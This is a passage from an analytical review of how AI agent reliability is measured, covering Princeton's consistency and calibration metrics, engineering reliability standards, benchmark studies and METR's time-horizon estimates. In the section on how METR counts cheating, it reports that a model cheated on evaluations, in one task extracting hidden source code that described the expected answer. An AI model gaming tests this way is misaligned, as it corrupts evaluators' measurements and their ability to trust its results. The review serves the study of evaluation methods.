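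They also reject the idea that testing has a fixed numerical limit. The figures that Butler and Finelli consider hopeless apply to systems such as flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli concede that testing could work if a system rarely receives inputs and engineers can test it much faster than it runs in service. A customer-service agent is closer to this case. The Princeton set-up allows at most five minutes for an airline task, so a company running 100 copies at once could finish 30,000 attempts in about a day.

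The company would then need thousands of realistic tasks instead of 26, and a judge it could trust. Littlewood and Strigini observe that as computers made long tests easy to run, doubts about the test equipment and the rule for recognising failures became more important. If the judge misses half of all violations, finding none in 130 runs supports an upper bound of 4.6% on the violation rate instead of 2.3%. Running more tests would reduce the statistical uncertainty but not the share of violations the judge misses.

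### How much the engineering sources settle

Rabanser and colleagues answer that their measure is only a working one, and that researchers can start measuring before they have a theory, as they did in early software engineering. They want measurement and theory to develop in parallel, so that theorists can try to explain findings such as the gap between accuracy and reliability.

The comparison with software engineering gives less support to the aggregate score, because a reliability score of 0.87 is not a count of anything, unlike failures per hour of use, which keeps its meaning whatever theory is later adopted.

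The engineering sources make the choice of dimensions somewhat less arbitrary. They give good reasons to look at repeated behaviour, unusual conditions and the severity of failures, and they would make it hard for a team to leave out safety because new models did well on it. But they don't determine the list, since a team could have started from the same industries and included maintainability or recoverability, or treated predictability as part of safety. Researchers could test how much the sources constrain the choice by giving the same standards to several groups of engineers who had not seen the Princeton paper and comparing the dimensions they chose.

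The sources do very little to help determine which formulas to use. Aviation's idea of consistency fits the preprint's mistaken formula at least as well as the corrected one, and diagnostic coverage has as strong a basis in engineering as any predictability metric in the study.

Engineering standards also depend on judgement. European guidance for certifying large aircraft derives its target of one failure per billion hours from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours. The guidance divides that rate by 100, on the openly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011)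 expect expert judgement to remain important in such claims, because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge that statistics can't remove. The aviation target still has an advantage over an equal weighting, since a reader can trace it back to accident records and dispute any step.

These sources give no support for the weights. Aircraft equipment cannot offset a failed lightning test with an excellent vibration result. When engineers combine numbers, they do so according to how the system works. In a fault tree, if either of two rare failures is enough to cause an accident, they add the probabilities, and if both must happen together and are independent, they multiply them. Suppose an airline's AI agent approves a wrong refund in 6% of cases and a separate check misses 10% of those. Wrong refunds then go out in 0.6% of cases, and halving either rate halves the number of wrong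 refunds. The airline can act on that figure without deciding how much weight to give consistency relative to robustness.

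## Whether slow progress in reliability appears under other measures

The Princeton finding is that agents' reliability is low, is improving slowly, and is improving more slowly than accuracy. Reliability can be low and still improve fast, as when an agent fails often but its failures halve every year. Studies with other metrics and tasks strongly support the claim that reliability is low, but their support for the claims about its trend is more mixed.

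### How low reliability is

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran computer-use agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. So it solved about 42% of the tasks only some of the time, which is more than it solved every time.

They also compared six models over three runs per task. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the share of a model's successful runs that came from tasks it solved all three times.

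| Model | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Successes from tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 67% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% |

The more accurate models were also more dependable on the tasks they could do. This is partly arithmetic, because a higher chance of success makes three successes in a row more likely. The table compares different companies' models, so it can't show how fast any of them improved.

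The gap between models depends on how much help they get. In another experiment, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong after a failed attempt and let it try again, up to five times. Kimi's rate of succeeding in all three runs rose from 35.7% to 63.4%, and Claude's rose from 61.2% to 70.6%, so the gap shrank from 26 points to seven. The simulated user knew what the grader would check, so it could give more specific feedback than most customers could.

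*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed three runs of 22 models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as Gmail and Google Calendar. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded in every run, 65.0% failed in every run and 22.5% gave mixed results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 57.4% of the tasks at least once and 30.6% every time. That model is now several versions old, but Claude Opus 5's drop from 66.5% to 47.5% over 20 runs on Thinkingbox suggests that newer models are still inconsistent.

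### Opposite trends from the same runs

Lee also takes the tasks a model can solve and measures the percentage it solves only some of the time. Subtracting that from 100% gives the percentage it solves every time, which is 53% for Claude Opus 4.5 and zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model. Across the 22 models, this second percentage has a 0.84 correlation with accuracy, so stronger models look much more reliable.

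Princeton's formula for outcome consistency gives the opposite result on the same runs. With three runs per task, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree and 0.11 if they don't. Outcome consistency calculated this way from Lee's table has a correlation of −0.76 with accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest score of the 22 models, 0.93, because it almost always fails. Claude Opus 4.5 scores 0.76.

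The disagreement comes from the tasks a model never solves, which get the maximum score under Princeton's formula but are excluded from Lee's measure. When a weak model starts to solve a hard task, it usually succeeds only some of the time, so its outcome consistency falls as its accuracy rises. This effect is strongest at accuracies below 50%, where all 22 models fall.

Lee compared models at one point in time, but the table includes some successive models from the same company. The last column below removes the part of outcome consistency that accuracy guarantees, using the same adjustment as the earlier discussion of GAIA.

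| Older and newer model | Accuracy | Solvable tasks solved every time | Outcome consistency | Adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5.1 | 19% to 33% | 38% to 51% | 0.85 to 0.81 | 0.76 to 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 11% to 36% | 13% to 48% | 0.84 to 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 30% to 39% | 42% to 39% | 0.79 to 0.72 | 0.74 to 0.70 |

Google's models improved a lot on two of the three measures, and OpenAI's improved less on the same two. Claude Sonnet became more accurate without becoming more consistent on any of them, although the fall from 42% to 39% is a difference of only one or two tasks. A company that upgrades its agent can't assume that consistency will improve along with accuracy.

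Lee concludes that better models alone will not make agents reliable, which fits poorly with the pattern across models. Lee bases this on comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. The successful runs used tools closer to the set used in most successful runs by other companies' models. After a step outside that set, the next step was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. This is good evidence about how runs go wrong, but it doesn't rule out that stronger models leave the set less often.

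Lee found weaker results with versions of the measure that took the order of the tools into account than with the version that ignored it. If the same holds for the tasks behind Princeton's trajectory metrics, repeating the same mix of actions may matter more for success than repeating their order.

### Five successive models on CORE-Bench

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up to the Princeton study, but it is not an independent check because all six Princeton authors also worked on it. It uses CORE-Bench, in which an agent gets the code and data of a published paper and has to reproduce a result. The researchers ran five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, five times each on the same tasks and applied four of the Princeton metrics: outcome consistency, resource consistency, calibration and discrimination.

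The more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in how much text they processed. This is evidence against a general claim that consistency fails to improve with accuracy. But the benchmark has become easy for these models, and high accuracy raises the minimum possible outcome consistency. In separate single runs on the 39 tasks, GPT-5 scored 84.6% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4%, which correspond to minimums of 0.48 and 0.90. Most of the improvement in outcome consistency could therefore have happened even if the remaining failures were as erratic as before.

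The agents judged their own success poorly and were underconfident, the opposite of Princeton's result. They succeeded in 93% of runs but gave an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence fell as more of their commands failed, although the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether they solved the task. None of the five agents seemed to distinguish its successes from its failures better than chance.

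This matters for the aggregate score because most of its rise came from the Brier score. Agents whose confidence stays at about 90% gain on the Brier score as they become more accurate, but if an agent always reported 32% confidence, its score would fall from 0.59 to 0.55 as its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 97.4%. Higher accuracy can therefore raise or lower "predictability", depending on the confidence level an agent keeps reporting.

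A single software choice can also change the apparent trend, because the comparison includes only five agents. GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate with an older version of the Codex CLI scaffold than with a later one. Nadgir and colleagues used the older version for GPT-5.1 and the later one for the other four models. They disclose this, and it is a reasonable way to avoid attributing a software problem to the model.

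### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times human experts on software tasks and fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the human time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%. The curve has the form

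$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours. The curve that gives these two figures puts its 99% horizon at about three minutes. A manager who needs 99% success could therefore give the model only three-minute tasks, even though a newspaper could report that it does ten-hour tasks.

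If $\beta$ stays the same from one model to the next, every horizon grows by the same factor, so a model with twice the 50% horizon also has twice the 80% horizon. METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends and expects a similar trend at stricter thresholds. Measured by growth rate, then, success at a stricter standard improves about as fast. But when both horizons double, the gap between them also doubles, from eight hours to 16 in the example.

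METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The fitted curve can't be used instead, because it approaches 100% as tasks get shorter and so can't represent an agent that fails 2% of tasks no matter how easy they are.

An 80% horizon also does not measure consistency between runs, since a model could reach 80% by always solving the same four out of every five tasks. METR found that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so its data could show whether the share of tasks with mixed results is shrinking in newer models.

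METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This probably refers to reliability within a task, which would explain the apparent conflict with the Princeton study. If each step has a 1% chance of an error the agent can't recover from, the agent completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%. This gain in per-step reliability appears as a higher accuracy score.

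### How METR counts cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
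|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR reported in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and at that rate a 24-fold increase would take more than two and a half years. METR had a standard rule, so nobody could accuse it of choosing one to suit the result. But it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, because fixing a rule in advance helps little when the data can't support an estimate.

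Changing the tasks had a smaller effect. METR (2026) made new estimates for 14 models in January using a new set of tasks, and most of them fell within the old confidence intervals.

METR's tasks have since become too easy for the strongest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff also had models design evaluations for them and found none of these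 useful. These results mostly concern what models can do, not how consistently they do it.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks like METR's exaggerate progress in real work. He reports that the 80% time horizon in OpenAI's internal research grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is some evidence for slow improvement outside benchmarks, but the data cover only a few months, and Naam compares progress with forecasts rather than with accuracy on the same work.

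### Percentage points and tenfold steps

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, while Princeton's scores are on a linear scale. The choice of scale affects which improvements look large.

| Success rate | Gain in points | Failures fall by a factor of | Failures avoided per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 75% | 25 | 2 | 250 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 2 | 50 |
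| 90% to 99% | 9 | 10 | 90 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |

An airline that pays for each wrong refund should care about the last column, which follows the linear scale. The logarithmic scale is more useful for deciding whether an agent can work unattended, because the time between failures is ten times as long at 99% as at 90%. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be important but almost invisible on a linear chart.

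The scale matters even more for forecasts. Rabanser and colleagues doubt their straight-line forecast of full reliability in about three years. In their current scores, the aggregate rose from 0.69 to 0.87 over about two years. A straight line through these points reaches 1 in about 17 months. If the shortfall from 1 instead keeps shrinking by the same proportion, which is closer to what they expect, the score reaches 0.99 in about six years and 0.999 in about 11.

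Neither forecast deserves much trust, since each rests on two data points. The logarithmic one is also hard to interpret because the aggregate averages different kinds of scores, so a tenfold cut in its shortfall does not mean that any kind of failure fell tenfold.

Logarithmic scales also rest on the assumption that multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption, and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

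### Running every combination

Researchers do not have to choose one formula and one scale. In a multiverse analysis, they run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. For the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy, they would take these steps:

1. Define "lags" so that every combination gives a clear answer. For example, reliability lags if its shortfall from a perfect score shrinks by a smaller proportion than the rate of failed tasks.
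2. List the choices and the defensible options for each, with a reason for every option.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense, such as a ratio with zero in the denominator.
4. Recalculate the trend for each remaining combination.
5. Report the share in which reliability lags, and find out which choices change the answer.

A full version for the Princeton data might look like this:

| Choice | Defensible options |
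|---|---|
| Tasks | GAIA, the airline tasks, or both |
| Consistency of outcomes | Princeton's formula, the version adjusted for accuracy, or the share of solvable tasks solved every time |
| Confidence | Brier score, discrimination, or the risk-coverage score |
| Robustness | All three tests, or only the rewritten instructions |
| Weights | Equal for each metric, equal for each dimension, or equal for each dimension with safety included |
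| Models | All 15, or only those that set a new record for accuracy |
| Scale | Points gained, or proportion of the shortfall removed |

This makes 648 combinations, which a computer could run in seconds from the records of individual runs.

The scores given earlier for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 are enough for a small version of this analysis, with six measures, two benchmarks, two starting models and two scales, or 48 combinations. The table shows the results on the proportional scale, which is the percentage of each shortfall that had disappeared by GPT-5.5.

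| | GAIA, from Claude 3 Haiku | Airline, from Claude 3 Haiku | GAIA, from GPT-5.2 | Airline, from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | **57%** | **74%** | **44%** | **48%** |
| Outcome consistency | Shortfall grew | 29% | 5% | 15% |
| Adjusted outcome consistency | Shortfall grew | 30% | 9% | Shortfall grew |
| Prompt robustness | 74% | No shortfall at the start | 67% | 100% |
| Calibration | 81% | 84% | 37% | 59% |
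| Discrimination | 11% | 53% | Shortfall grew | 35% |
| Princeton's aggregate | 32% | 63% | 25% | 42% |

Reliability lags behind accuracy in 17 of the 23 combinations that allow a comparison, and all six exceptions are for prompt robustness or calibration. When progress is measured in points, reliability lags in 23 of 24 combinations. In the exception, calibration and accuracy both rose by about 50 points. Across both scales, reliability lags in 40 of 47 combinations, or 85%.

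The claim that progress is slow is less well supported, and it fits consistency much better than reliability as a whole. In the two columns that start from Claude 3 Haiku, which cover about two years, the shortfall more than halved in five of the 11 usable cells and grew in two. Calibration improved quickly on both benchmarks, while outcome consistency improved slowly on one and got worse on the other.

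The 85% is a share of the combinations, not the probability that the claim is true. The combinations reuse the same runs and the same three models, so an unlucky batch of runs could affect many of them at once. A full analysis would repeat the calculation on resampled tasks to see how much the share varies by chance.

### Who decides what is defensible

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that someone still has to choose which options to include. In the table above, leaving out both measures of outcome consistency would reduce the share of cells in which reliability lags from 74% to 60%. Leaving out prompt robustness and calibration instead would raise it to 100%. A researcher could defend either list, and one who had seen the results could choose the list that gave the answer she wanted.

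She could also pad the list with similar metrics. Outcome consistency and its adjusted version are closely related, so including both counts nearly the same evidence twice. Ten slight variations on a favourite formula could dominate the total while making the analysis look unusually thorough.

Requiring evidence of validity would shorten the list of metrics, but choosing among them would still take judgement. The requirement would clearly exclude the preprint's formula for outcome consistency, but calibration is a harder case. It depends on accuracy, which is a good reason to exclude it as a measure of self-knowledge, but a deployer who only wants to know whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate has an equally good reason to keep it.

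The breakdown by choice is therefore more useful than the overall share. With it, a reader who distrusts calibration can see what changes when calibration is left out. Two people who disagree about the trend can also see that their disagreement is over whether calibration belongs in the average.

A multiverse analysis that recomputes the Princeton team's results under many formulas cannot reveal what happens under conditions the team did not test. It would not show, for example, that agents on another benchmark give an average confidence of 32%. It would also miss differences between scaffolds, because the team used only one scaffold per benchmark. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of tasks with Codex CLI and 51.3% with a different scaffold.

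The Princeton team and a group of sceptics could each write a list of measures before the next major models come out, giving a reason for each choice. If reliability lagged under both lists, neither group's preferences could easily explain the result.
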